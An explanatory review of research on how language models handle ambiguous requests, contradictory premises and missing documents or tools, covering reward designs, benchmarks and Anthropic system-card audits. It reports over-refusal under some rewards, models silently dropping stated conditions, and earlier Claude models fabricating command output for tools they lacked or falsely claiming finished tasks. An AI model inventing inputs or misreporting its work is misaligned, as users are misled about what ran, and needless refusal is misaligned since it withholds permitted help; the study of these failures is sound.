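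Suppose Olivia's two scoring rules (5 and 2, or 4 and 7) are equally likely. A guess then averages 50 points for accuracy. Asking or giving both answers raises this to 100, but asking loses α points and giving both answers loses βm, where m is the number of extra words. With 15 extra words and β = 0.7, the conditional answer loses 10.5 points, so it scores higher than asking if α is 20 but lower if α is 2. The five-level reward always scores asking higher.

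In training, one copy of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, played a user with one interpretation of the request in mind, and another copy played the assistant. For each request and each pair of penalties, the researchers sampled many conversations and found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across interpretations. They then fine-tuned the assistant on the best conversations that followed that sequence. Averaging across interpretations keeps the model from learning to guess just because one guess happened to be right.

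On AmbigQA, the trained assistant asked a clarifying question in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty for asking, 43% at α = 2 and 18% at α = 20. It listed several answers in 29% of conversations when the penalty on words was low and 9% when it was high. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was told the penalties in its prompt but not trained on them, asked *more* often as the penalty for asking rose, from 24% to 50%. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often as that penalty rose, but it listed several answers in more than half of its conversations at every penalty level.

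Asking selectively also produced better answers. On ambiguous questions about financial documents, the trained assistant scored 65.7 for accuracy while asking in 43% of conversations. The untrained model scored 62.7 when made to ask every time and 52.3 when made to answer directly. Part of this gain probably comes from training on good answers, not only from choosing well between asking and answering.

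Conditional answers were the weak point. Berant and colleagues tested the model on AmbigQA questions where changing the penalty per word should have changed whether it listed several answers. It made the right change in only 9% of these cases, compared with 45% in the equivalent test for asking questions. They suspect the original model wrote poor lists, which left few good examples to learn from.

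### An answer for each reading

A conditional answer can be a formula when the missing fact is a number, but many requests are ambiguous in ways that no formula can express. The answer then has to go through the possible readings. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and each reading needs a different database query.

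Saparina and Lapata train a model to write out up to five readings, each followed by its answer. They use two rewards, depending on the question. For an ambiguous question, the reward is recall, the share of the valid answers that the model gave. For a clear question it is precision, the share of the model's answers that were right. If every answer it gives is correct for its reading, the rewards look like this:

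| What the model gives | Question with two readings | Question with one reading |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two answers | 1 | 0.5 |

The reward requires only a set of correct answers for each question. Nobody has to write out the readings or the clarifying questions, so the training data is much cheaper to collect.

They trained Qwen3 4B with a relative of GRPO on two tasks, answering questions about a passage in conversation (Abg-CoQA) and writing database queries (Ambrosia). They also tested the model trained on Ambrosia on AmbiQT, a set of database questions it had not trained on. This table gives the percentage of ambiguous questions for which the model found every valid answer:

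| Method | Abg-CoQA | Ambrosia | AmbiQT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the same 4B model | 45.5 | 3.8 | 9.3 |
| Prompting a 235B model (better of two versions) | 50.4 | 18.3 | 38.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.3 | 58.8 | 9.1 |
| Recall and precision rewards | 61.0 | 74.1 | 49.1 |

These results are impressive for such a small model. The AmbiQT column is the most convincing because the fine-tuned model's performance collapsed there, while the model trained by reinforcement learning still beat a model almost sixty times its size. Three annotators judged that the stated reading fitted its answer about 90% of the time, although the reward was calculated without using the readings.

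Precision was worse. On clear questions in Abg-CoQA, only 41% of the model's answers were right, compared with 71% after supervised fine-tuning. The model usually included the right answer, so it must often have given two or more answers to a question that had only one. This is unsurprising given the training mixture. By the table of rewards above, a model that can't tell whether a question has one reading or two should give both answers whenever ambiguity is more than 50% likely. Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous examples until they made up 75% of the training data, up from 11% in the original Abg-CoQA training set. On clear database questions, where running a query gives an exact check, precision was higher, at 75%.

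They argue that when safety matters, giving too many readings is better than silently committing to the wrong one. That seems right for a handful of readings on an important question. But most everyday requests are presumably clear, and a model that kept offering a second interpretation would soon be tiresome. Some training examples also had "Unknown" as a valid answer, and the model learned to offer "the question is ambiguous" as a reading, with "Unknown" as its answer, too often.

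*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) has a model list a set number of distinct candidate answers and rewards it for how many are valid. On a question with one right answer, the model earns full credit if any candidate is right, so it loses nothing for also listing wrong ones. This helps when the candidates can be tested, as with computer code, but otherwise a user would have to pick the right one unaided. *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the shortage of labelled data. Its program finds questions with several valid answers by running many searches and checking the evidence for each result, and its reward accepts any of the answers found.

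If the points in Olivia's contest are whole numbers, she got 1, 3, 7 or 9 problems right. A reward that checks only the answers would give full recall to a bare list of those four numbers, even though the list, unlike the formula, wouldn't show the user which scoring rule leads to which number.

### Should a stated assumption lose points?

The five-level reward penalises the answer "assuming 5 points and 2 off, seven" by 0.3. OpenAI's default for its own models is more favourable to conditional answers like this, and Berant and colleagues write that a best guess may be acceptable when little is at stake.

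The problem about 11 shows how the penalty can discourage a helpful answer. A helpful person would probably say, "Assuming the definition also covers larger numbers, 28." Asking whether it does would be pedantic, and abstaining more so. Yet the five-level reward ranks this answer below both a clarifying question and a bare refusal. The reward also depends heavily on phrasing. "If the definition also covers larger numbers, the answer is 28" gives the user the same information, but a judge might well call it a conditional answer and award 0.6 instead of −0.3.

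There is a serious case for the penalty, however, because a model's assumptions come from its habits, which may be bad. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites evidence that image-reading models fill gaps with negative stereotypes, and that shopping agents become easy to influence when they don't know what the user wants. In one of the studies it cites, small nudges swayed many models when products had matching ratings and prices, and a description of the user's preferences suppressed the effect. Stating the assumption would only partly help, because a user who reads "assuming you prefer the first option" can object but won't learn that the page layout led the model to assume this.

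Results from research agents also seem at first to count against stating assumptions. Wen and colleagues sorted agents' responses to incomplete queries by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption or showed no sign of noticing the gap. The last was most common. Agents that did notice usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four kinds of incomplete query, the reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than those that showed no sign of noticing the gap.

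This doesn't show that stating an assumption makes an answer worse, because the agents chose when to state one. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have noticed mainly the severe gaps and missed ones mild enough to fill correctly by luck. A fair test would run the same queries twice, with the agent stating its assumption in only one of the runs. The result still suggests that guessing is a poor choice when a long research task has a severe gap, even if the agent states its guess, because the user discovers the mistake only after reading the whole report.

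The right reply also depends on who is asking. *LHAW* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same kind of incomplete tasks with different descriptions of the user. In one, the user was a busy executive, and the agent was to make reasonable assumptions about minor details and interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Each question improved the result more when the user's time was more valuable, so the agent apparently saved its questions for gaps that mattered. A fixed penalty for assumptions can't produce this behaviour, because the same reply is right for the executive and wrong for a supervisor who wants to be consulted.

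Berant and colleagues' reward can favour either answering on an assumption or asking. If the assumption is right with probability p, answering earns an average of 100p for accuracy, while asking earns 100 − α. Ignoring answer length, assuming is better when p is above 1 − α/100, or 80% for α = 20. "The definition also covers larger numbers" would probably exceed this threshold, and "5 points and 2 off" would not. But their training treated all readings of a question as equally likely, so the model could not learn that some assumptions are much safer than others. Teaching it that would require data on what users meant, such as their corrections after an assistant guesses.

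## Contradictory premises and documents that lack the answer

If a prompt leaves out a fact, a model can answer conditionally by showing how the result depends on that fact. To answer a contradictory prompt conditionally, the model must say which statement it is dropping, because the statements cannot all be true.

Take the full contest problem, with ten problems, 5 points for a right answer, 2 off for a wrong one and a score of 29, and add the sentence "Six were right." Six right answers and four wrong ones give 30 − 8 = 22 points, so the new sentence contradicts the score. If we drop the score, Olivia got six right. If we drop the count, she got seven. Changing the number of problems doesn't help, because six right answers give 30 points, and bringing that down to 29 would take half a wrong answer. (A penalty of a quarter of a point instead of 2 would work, but that also leaves six right.)

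The possible responses now look like this:

| Response | What the model might write |
|---|---|
| Silent choice | Seven. |
| Stated assumption | Assuming the score of 29 is correct, seven. |
| Abstention | The question has no answer as written, because six right answers would give 22 points. |
| Conditional answer | Seven if the score is correct, six if the count is. |
| Clarifying question | Six right answers would give 22 points, not 29. Is the count wrong, or the score? |

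When premises conflict, the model's error is to silently choose one and ignore another, instead of inventing a premise. The clarifying question has to mention the conflict, because a user asked only for the score would probably repeat 29 without noticing anything wrong.

Dropping a statement doesn't always make the question answerable. If Olivia had scored 30 and the prompt gave no count, dropping the score would leave every number from zero to ten possible. The model would then have to ask for the correct score, as it would for any missing fact.

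### How models handle impossible maths problems

Models often reach a contradiction and then drop a condition without saying so. In *From Blind Solvers to Logical Thinkers*, Rahman, Ye and colleagues (2024) asked models for the sum of two consecutive positive even numbers whose squares differ by 58. If the smaller number is x, the squares differ by 4x + 4, so x would have to be 13.5, which isn't even. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 all reached 13.5. Gemini then used 12 and 14 and answered 26, while Claude used 14 and 16 and answered 30. The squares of those pairs differ by 52 and 60, so both models had dropped the condition that they differ by 58. GPT-4 answered that the problem must contain a mistake.

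This problem comes from a set made by having GPT-4 rewrite 2,000 valid problems to make them unsolvable. GPT-4 then kept 635 that it judged to be both flawed and hard to recognise as flawed, and the final set contains the 363 of those that two annotators agreed had no solution. Ten models from 2024 detected 20% of the flaws on average, and the best, Gemini 1.5 Pro, detected 33%. Fifteen graduate students, who attempted ten problems each, detected 21%.

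When Rahman and colleagues told Gemini that a problem might be unsolvable, it detected 96% of the flaws. This result is hard to interpret because every problem was flawed, so a model that always repeated the hint would have scored 100%. Six of the ten models detected more flaws when given a false hint that the problem was valid than when given no hint, although Rahman and colleagues conclude that the false hint misled the models. Models probably treat problems as valid by default, so this hint changes little.

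Some of the flaws can be detected only with common sense. In one problem, eight pounds of feathers and two ounces of gold cost $932, and so do 14 pounds of feathers and three ounces of gold. GPT-4 Turbo answered that five pounds of feathers and five ounces of gold cost $5,825. The equations do give that figure, but they also imply that feathers cost minus $233 a pound. The problem is contradictory only if we add the unstated premise that prices are positive.

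*Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai et al., 2026) tests 19 models on 1,129 altered problems, each paired with its original. About 29% contain inconsistent conditions, and most of the others make a false mathematical assumption, confuse units or lack a fact. In one original problem, Zaid earns $6,000, spends two thirds on rent, donates a quarter of the remainder and gives his daughter $700, which leaves him with $800. In the altered version he donates three quarters of the remainder, so he is $200 short of the $700. A reasoning model wrote more than 14,000 tokens about the altered problem, although one sentence would have been enough to point out the inconsistency.

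A judge model gave each reply full credit if it identified the flaw, explained it and proposed a valid correction, and half credit if it did so only partly. These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy on original problems | Score on altered problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 82% |
| Grok 3 with reasoning | 94% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 22% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 3.1 8B with reasoning training) | 88% | 63% |
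| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 89% | 27% |

Reasoning training seems to have helped here, although the same kind of training lowered abstention in *AbstentionBench*. One likely reason is that calculating exposes many of these flaws. Zaid's shortfall appears only in the last subtraction, so a model that works carefully will find it, but calculation can't supply a missing number. Ma and colleagues also scored differently, giving credit for pointing out the flaw, whereas *AbstentionBench* gives credit for declining to answer.

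Many models still miss contradictions in long arguments. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (November 2026) placed a contradictory premise in chains of logical steps. None of the five instruction-tuned models detected any of the contradictions, and they usually followed the chain to its end and replied "True". Larger reasoning models did better than smaller ones, but none reached 95%. In classical logic anything follows from contradictory premises, so "True" is strictly a valid deduction, but it is useless to someone who doesn't know that the premises conflict.

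### Training on contradictions

There is much less evidence about training models on contradictions than on omissions. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on replies that briefly explained what was wrong with a problem. On problems outside the training set, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 41% to 49%, and its accuracy on the original problems barely changed. Qwen2.5-3B's score rose from 35% to 46%, but its accuracy on the original problems fell from 71% to 68%.

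Prompting produced a larger gain than fine-tuning, 23 points compared with 8, though the two tests used different selections of problems. Adding a one-sentence instruction such as "Please solve these problems with criticism" raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 44% to 67% on a larger set of problems and lowered its accuracy on the original problems by 1.4 points.

*Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, which trains on problems with planned contradictions, uses reinforcement learning. On a contradictory problem the model earns 1 for the word "unsolvable" and 0 for an invented solution. Calling a solvable problem unsolvable loses 0.5. With 1 point for a right answer, s for the probability that the problem is solvable and c for the model's chance of solving it if so, answering is better when

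s > 1 / (1.5 + c).

For c = 0.9, the model should say "unsolvable" once it is 58% sure of a contradiction. A harsher penalty for false alarms made the model slightly more accurate on solvable problems but much worse at detecting unsolvable ones.

This reward doesn't require the model to say which statements conflict. Other training sets mix contradictions with omissions and reward both in the same way. Synthetic Unanswerable Math includes impossible conditions among its edits, and Tong and colleagues' pipeline alters some conditions and deletes others. Their five-level reward would give "seven if the score is correct, six if the count is" a higher score than a bare refusal, though it doesn't check the numbers.

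The data for a stricter reward already exists. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) describes how to build test problems by inserting a false statement and recording why it conflicts with the rest of the problem. In one problem, Mike has five face masks, and the correct statement that three times that number is 15 is changed to say it is 10. A developer could reward a model for identifying the inserted statement.

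This would work for Mike's masks, where the inserted statement is bad arithmetic, but not for Olivia's contest. Nothing in the prompt shows that "Six were right" was added later, so a model could just as reasonably reject the score. A fairer reward would accept any correction that works. For problems built from equations, a program could delete the statement the model names, solve the rest, and compare the result with the model's answer. Dropping the count and answering seven would pass, as would dropping the score and answering six, but dropping the number of problems would fail. The reward could be highest for a reply that gives both valid corrections.

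### When documents disagree

Many contradictions come from documents the user didn't write. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection for passages relevant to a question, and a model answers from them. The passages may disagree, and the user often hasn't read them, so asking the user to clarify may not help. But a date or an obvious error may show which passage to drop.

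Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, train models to respond differently to different kinds of disagreement. They sort sets of documents into five types:

- no conflict
- complementary information, where each document supplies part of the answer
- conflicting opinions or research findings
- outdated information
- misinformation

When researchers disagree, the model should give a balanced summary of both sides. When one document is out of date or wrong, the model should pick the correct answer. It should abstain only if the documents don't support any answer, and then it must write an exact refusal sentence.

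The training and validation set has 943 examples, 294 of which require a refusal. A group of language models labelled each document and the type of conflict, and people reviewed the labels. Before answering, the trained model writes its judgement of each document and then names the type of conflict. Mishra and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning. They tested four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 736 new examples, using both a detailed prompt and a 40-word one. The table gives averages for the four models before and after training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

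| Measure | Detailed prompt | 40-word prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing when the documents support no answer (F1) | 0.35 → 0.89 | 0.02 → 0.89 |
| Responding as the type of conflict requires | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.74 → 0.79 |
| Claims that a cited document supports | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.07 → 0.83 |
| Reaching the correct conclusion, where there is one | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.74 → 0.69 |

The large improvement is in refusing when evidence is missing. The score for handling conflicts, in the second row, rose by only about five points, and the judge models that assigned it agreed only moderately with human reviewers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.41). Telling the trained models the correct type of conflict raised the score by another 1.3 points on average, so misclassifying the conflict doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

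The third row's jump under the short prompt overstates the benefit of training, because that prompt gives the untrained models no instructions for citing documents. In the last row, training slightly lowered the share of correct conclusions under the short prompt. Over-abstention was limited. The trained models chose correctly between answering and refusing on at least 92.7% of all examples, so they wrongly refused at most about 9% of the answerable ones.

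Writing out the judgements helped, but it made the outputs about ten times longer. Mishra and colleagues also trained two models on the same examples without this reasoning, and both did worse on every measure under the short prompt.

Researchers don't agree on what a model should do with conflicting opinions. In their work on pairwise training, Li and colleagues tested models on 458 questions from a collection that Mishra and colleagues also use. They count "I don't know" as the correct response to conflicting opinions, so a balanced summary would score zero. They also count it as correct when documents are complementary, which is odd because those documents don't disagree and together may answer the question well.

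Other training methods reward the model only for picking a side. *ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO with a reward of 1 for matching a stored answer and 0 for anything else. It trains on documents that contradict each other and on documents that contradict what the model learned earlier. When one kind of conflict produces a weaker training signal, the method samples extra responses for it, starting partway through failed attempts. With Qwen2.5-7B, overlap with the stored answers on a separate test was 59%, compared with 53% for ordinary GRPO. The approach makes sense if the evidence favours one document, but if two equally good documents disagree, it encourages a confident guess, because presenting both answers or abstaining gets a reward of 0.

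Models often choose between conflicting claims even without such training. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information and included "Can't be answered" among the options. Most models chose an answer in the majority of cases, although they had too little information to resolve the conflict. When the researchers added the source of each claim, the models favoured some types of source over others, and 11 of the 13 ranked the types in the same order as when they could not abstain.

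Rewarding a model for acknowledging a conflict may be easier than rewarding it for a particular resolution. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes instructions for a judge that checks whether sources substantially disagree and whether the agent mentioned the disagreement. An agent that blends conflicting sources into one conclusion without comment gets a low grade. Under the instructions, differences in wording or detail don't count as conflicts, which should discourage agents from reporting disagreements that don't exist.

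### Refusing when the evidence is missing

A search can also return documents on the right topic that don't contain the answer. Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, create this situation by replacing every relevant document with similar ones from a keyword search. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with PPO on questions that need facts from several Wikipedia passages. The training set includes versions with all the evidence, with extra irrelevant documents, and without the evidence. For versions without the evidence, the correct response is a fixed refusal code.

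The reward has several parts:

- **Correctness:** a bonus for the right answer or a correct refusal, and an equal penalty otherwise. The amount grows from 3 to 7 during training.
- **Relevance:** the relevance of the model's reasoning to the question, minus that of the most relevant document, both scored by a ranking model.
- **Quality:** a score from another model for fluency and helpfulness, with a weight of 0.8.
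- **Format:** 1 for following the template and −1 for breaking it. A response that doesn't end properly loses a further 2.

The relevance part should encourage the model to combine facts from several documents, because the combination can be more relevant than any one of them. But it measures relevance to the question, not whether the documents support the answer, so a fluent but made-up answer might also score well. The correctness part has to discourage such answers.

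The researchers tested the model on four sets of questions, two of them biomedical. These are the averages without extra irrelevant documents:

| Outcome | Untrained | Trained without the relevance part | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused when the evidence was missing | 62.7% | 94.6% | 90.3% |
| Right when the evidence was present | 43.3% | 48.5% | 54.4% |
| Refused when the evidence was present | 9.9% | 35.9% | 28.2% |

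The full reward improved both refusals and answers, but nearly tripled wrong refusals. Rajapakse and de Rijke describe the refusals as better calibrated, which is true only compared with training without the relevance part. They accept the extra caution as a deliberate trade-off for fields such as medicine and law.

The averages combine very different results for familiar and unfamiliar questions. On the kind of question used in training, wrong refusals rose only from 7.5% to 8.8%. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require unstated reasoning steps, they rose from 9.2% to 54.6%. The paper also reports 85.6% wrong refusals and 34.5% right answers on StrategyQA when irrelevant documents were added. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of the same responses.

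The correctness part gives the model a reason to refuse hard questions. As with Synthetic Unanswerable Math, answering is better only when s > 1/(1 + c), where s is now the probability that the evidence is present. On questions that the model gets right a third of the time, it should refuse unless it is more than 75% sure that the evidence is there. Penalising wrong answers less than wrong refusals would reduce this pressure, but would also encourage guessing when the evidence is missing.

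### Removing the sentence the model relies on

Replacing whole documents may leave obvious signs that the answer is missing. The German AI company Aleph Alpha instead removes only the decisive evidence. In *Bounding Hallucinations*, Parcalabescu gives the example of a buyer who finds a defect in a delivery and notifies the supplier by signed letter 15 working days later. The contract allows only ten days, so the notice is late. If the search misses that clause but finds another that requires written notice, a model may wrongly conclude that the notice was valid.

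The training method is a game with three players, and it takes its names from a type of proof in complexity theory. Arthur is the language model. Merlin and Morgana are procedures that choose which parts of the documents Arthur can see. Merlin tries to help Arthur answer correctly, and Morgana tries to trick it into answering without evidence. Each training step works like this:

1. A program hides one sentence at a time and measures how much Arthur's probability of giving the correct answer falls. This ranks the sentences by how much Arthur relies on them.
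2. Merlin hides the least important sentences, and Morgana hides the most important ones. In the contract, Morgana would hide the ten-day limit and leave the clause about written notice.
3. Arthur responds to the full documents, to Merlin's version and to Morgana's, without knowing which is which. It should answer the first two and abstain on the third.

Arthur can't do well by always guessing or always abstaining. The method also repeats the ranking as Arthur changes, so if Arthur begins to rely on a different clue, Morgana can hide that one next. Nobody has to write or label unanswerable questions, which makes the method practical for a company's own files. It would also suit Olivia's contest, where Morgana would probably hide the points and leave Olivia's name.

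The method works with supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. In the GRPO version, Arthur produces several responses to each set of documents. It earns a reward for answering correctly on the full documents and on Merlin's version, and for abstaining on Morgana's. In the supervised version, developers can make Arthur more cautious by giving Morgana's examples more weight, but Arthur may then refuse questions it could have answered.

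Ranking sentences one at a time can underrate repeated information. If a contract states the deadline twice, hiding either sentence alone makes little difference, so both may rank as unimportant. Morgana could then leave both visible, and training would teach Arthur to abstain even though the answer is in the text. Parcalabescu reports that the method's choices closely matched those from an exhaustive search, so such mistakes may be uncommon, but official documents often repeat information.

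Across five question-answering benchmarks, training reduced wrong answers without sufficient evidence by up to 35 percentage points compared with prompting, and by 18 to 20 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Parcalabescu also calculates a "grounding score", a lower limit on how much information Arthur's answers take from the documents. If e is the combined rate of answering without evidence and failing to answer with it, the limit in bits is

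1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

An error rate of 5% gives a score of 0.71, 10% gives 0.53 and 25% gives 0.19. Training raised the score by up to 0.38. The score covers only questions that the model can already answer correctly, so a developer also needs to check ordinary accuracy.

### Questions about a particular time

Some documents contain many relevant facts, but none that applies to the period in the question. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. She was between marriages then, but GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, whom she married later. The expected response is "No Answer", although "nobody" would be more informative.

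Zhou and colleagues first trained small models to imitate reasoning written by OpenAI's o1, then trained them with GRPO. A correct "No Answer" earns 1. On an answerable question, an exact answer earns 2 and a partial word match earns part of a point. Answering an unanswerable question or abstaining on an answerable one earns 0, and following the format adds 0.5. Let s be the probability that a question is answerable and c the probability that the model answers it exactly if it is. Even without the partial credit, answering earns more on average than abstaining when s > 1/(1 + 2c). For a model that solves 40% of answerable questions, this threshold is 56%, compared with 71% under Rajapakse and de Rijke's correctness reward.

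The trained Qwen2.5-1.5B gave exactly the expected response to 43% of the easier questions and 36% of the harder ones, compared with 40% and 30% for GPT-4o with the same documents. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning improved abstention on the easier questions but worsened it on the harder ones, where the model answered many more questions that had no answer.

Changing the share of unanswerable questions did not solve this. With the original 12.4%, the model rarely abstained. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share to 50%, it abstained on every question.

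The trained model also almost stopped abstaining on other kinds of question. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B abstained on 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions in a reading test. After reinforcement learning on the easier questions about time, it abstained on 11. Wrong abstentions in the same test fell from 1,047 to 4, so the original model had been abstaining fairly indiscriminately. Rajapakse and de Rijke's model instead refused too many unfamiliar questions, perhaps because their reward was more favourable to refusing. In both cases, as in *Abstain-R1*, the model's tendency to answer or abstain carried over to new questions better than its ability to judge when it should abstain.

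## Missing inputs in commercial models

People who use a commercial assistant often leave out part of the input. They may forget to attach a contract they want summarised, or paste in a template that still contains "[customer name]". The assistant may also lack a tool that the request depends on, such as access to the user's files. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published tests of both situations. It uses the term "input hallucination" for cases where the model makes something up about its own context, as distinct from a factual hallucination, which is about the world.

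A request to summarise an absent contract is an extreme case of an underspecified prompt, since almost any summary would fit it. The user can fix this by attaching the file. A missing tool is harder to fix, because few users can connect a database from within the chat. In that case, the most useful response is to explain what the model can't do and offer help that doesn't need the missing tool.

### The behaviour OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

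OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" as a default in the first edition of the Model Spec. A later edition reworded this to "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Under the new wording, stating an assumption is also an approved response.

In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI ties the choice to possible harm. The assistant should "reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent". The example of the deleted desktop files illustrates this principle, since a small gap in the request can have a large effect. OpenAI separately addresses mistakes in carrying out a task, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine, and its remedies for these include expressing uncertainty. The Spec therefore roughly distinguishes facts missing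 from the prompt, which call for a question, from facts the model may have wrong, which call for a warning.

The rules on assumptions and uncertainty are both guidelines, the weakest level in the Spec, while "Do not lie" ranks higher. OpenAI explains in its summary that users and developers can override guidelines. This makes sense for clarifying questions. If a company's program sends forms to a model overnight, nobody is there to reply, and the developer may prefer an answer with its assumptions listed. A fixed reward for asking can't teach a model to follow instructions about whether to ask, but Berant and colleagues' method could, because it states the penalty for asking a question in the prompt and varies that penalty during training.

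Anthropic's constitution describes the values the company wants Claude to have. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of one of Anthropic's reports, lists the honesty standards the company uses to assess whether a model follows the constitution. One is calibration, which means expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. Another is non-deception, which rules out creating false impressions by omission. Non-deception covers fabricated premises better than a simple ban on false statements would, because a premise such as "Olivia answered seven problems correctly" may happen to be true but still leaves the user believing that the incomplete problem supports it. The list also includes a warning against vague or heavily hedged answers meant to avoid controversy, so a model can't meet the standards by being evasive about everything.

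These standards mostly concern what a model may assert, while OpenAI's rule concerns what it should do next. Replying only "I can't tell" is well calibrated but doesn't obtain the missing contract. The conditional answer "Assuming 5 points and 2 off, seven" seems acceptable under both documents, although researchers disagree about whether training should penalise such answers.

### A thousand prompts with something missing

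In April 2026, Anthropic described its tests of invented inputs in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a long report on a model's abilities and risks.) There are two sets of 500 prompts, and each prompt gets a single reply:

| Set | What is missing | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | The prompt asks the model to run code or a shell command, read a file or query a database, but no such tool is available | Decline and say that it lacks the tool |
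| Missing context | A placeholder is still blank, a named attachment is absent, or the user mentions an earlier conversation that never happened | Acknowledge the gap and ask for the missing context |

Earlier Claude models often responded to the missing-tool prompts by writing a fake command and a fake result, as if the command had run. This is arguably worse than inventing the points in Olivia's contest, because someone who sees the output of a database query has good reason to think the query ran. Mythos Preview instead said it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command for users to run themselves.

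Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview had the lowest hallucination rate on both sets, but the card gives the rates only in charts. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Mythos Preview did not hallucinate on 84.8% of prompts with missing tools and 93.8% of prompts with missing context. The best earlier results were 61.8% for missing tools, from Claude Haiku 4.5, and 80.8% for missing context, from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview "consistently" stated that it lacked the tool, which is too strong because the model hallucinated on 76 of the 500 prompts.

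*Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest or does the System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the caption of a nearby chart in the system card gives Mythos Preview the highest "dishonesty rate", at 80%, when the context suggests an honesty rate. The direction of the result for invented inputs is clear, because the card's text states that Mythos Preview hallucinated least.

The largest improvement in the charts, Mythos Preview's over Claude Opus 4.6 on the missing-tool prompts, is the least informative. Opus 4.6 avoided hallucinating on only 26.0% of these prompts, but Anthropic had chosen them because Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate on them. Anthropic acknowledges that this selection raised Opus 4.6's hallucination rate. Such selection can make equally good models look very different. Suppose two models each hallucinate on 500 of 5,000 prompts, with 250 prompts in common. If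 a test keeps only the 500 prompts that the first model failed, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 50%. Comparing Mythos Preview with Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 is fairer, and it still shows gains of 23 and 13 percentage points.

Every prompt in both sets has something missing, and Anthropic describes no matching set of complete prompts. The test therefore can't detect over-abstention, such as replying "I don't see an attachment" to someone who attached one.

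The description also doesn't say how a grader should treat replies that neither ask for the missing input nor invent it. If a user wants a letter but forgets to fill in the customer's name, the model could write the whole letter and leave the name visibly blank. This is much like a conditional answer, and most users would probably prefer it to a question. It would work badly for a missing contract, because the model could write almost nothing without the contract.

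Another test in the card is meant to distinguish a model that doesn't know a premise is false from one that knows but doesn't say so. It uses made-up concepts, theories and research. The model gets one question about whether the thing exists and another that assumes it does, such as how people typically apply it. Anthropic counts the model as dishonest if it rejects the false premise when asked directly but accepts it when answering the other question. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that, by this measure, Mythos Preview was honest 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Haiku 4.5.

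Su and Cardie's similar comparison left it unclear what the models had recognised. Using made-up concepts avoids some of that difficulty because the correct answer to the direct question is certain. But a model that treats the fictional theory as real both times is consistent, so it doesn't count as dishonest, even though it misleads its user just as badly.

### From a separate test to an audit score

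Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1. The two are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards in areas such as biology. The card's honesty section no longer includes the test of a thousand prompts with missing inputs. The card reports input hallucination only through a measure in an automated audit, which Anthropic was already using in April alongside that test.

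In the audit, a Claude model tries to draw out bad behaviour from the model under test. It works from about 2,100 scenario descriptions and can write the user's messages, set standing instructions, invent tools and fake their results. In some sessions, the model under test uses real tools on an isolated computer. Another Claude model then scores each of the roughly 4,100 sessions on several dozen types of behaviour.

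In this audit, Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier Claude models did, and it was less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task. The audit is closer to real use than the April test because a session can run through many messages and include files the model has to read.

However, the audit's definition of input hallucination covers any serious misrepresentation of files, tool results or the user's earlier messages. It puts inventing a missing contract in the same category as misreporting a contract the model has read, although the model should have asked for the contract in the first case and read more carefully in the second. The improvement could come from a reduction in either failure.

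The audit scores also can't be converted into rates. The judge scores nearly every session for every type of behaviour, including sessions where that behaviour is unlikely to arise. If an input were missing in only 100 of the 4,100 sessions, a model that scored 8 out of 10 for hallucination in those and 0 in the rest would average 0.20. A much better model that scored 4 instead of 8 would average 0.10. Anthropic therefore advises using the scores mainly to compare models.

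Even the comparisons depend on the judge, Claude Mythos 5, which was one of the models compared. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong review of the card, describes it as a fundamental problem that one AI model talks to another and a third grades the result. A judge that tends to overlook a missing file when it answers a user may also overlook one when it grades responses for invented inputs.

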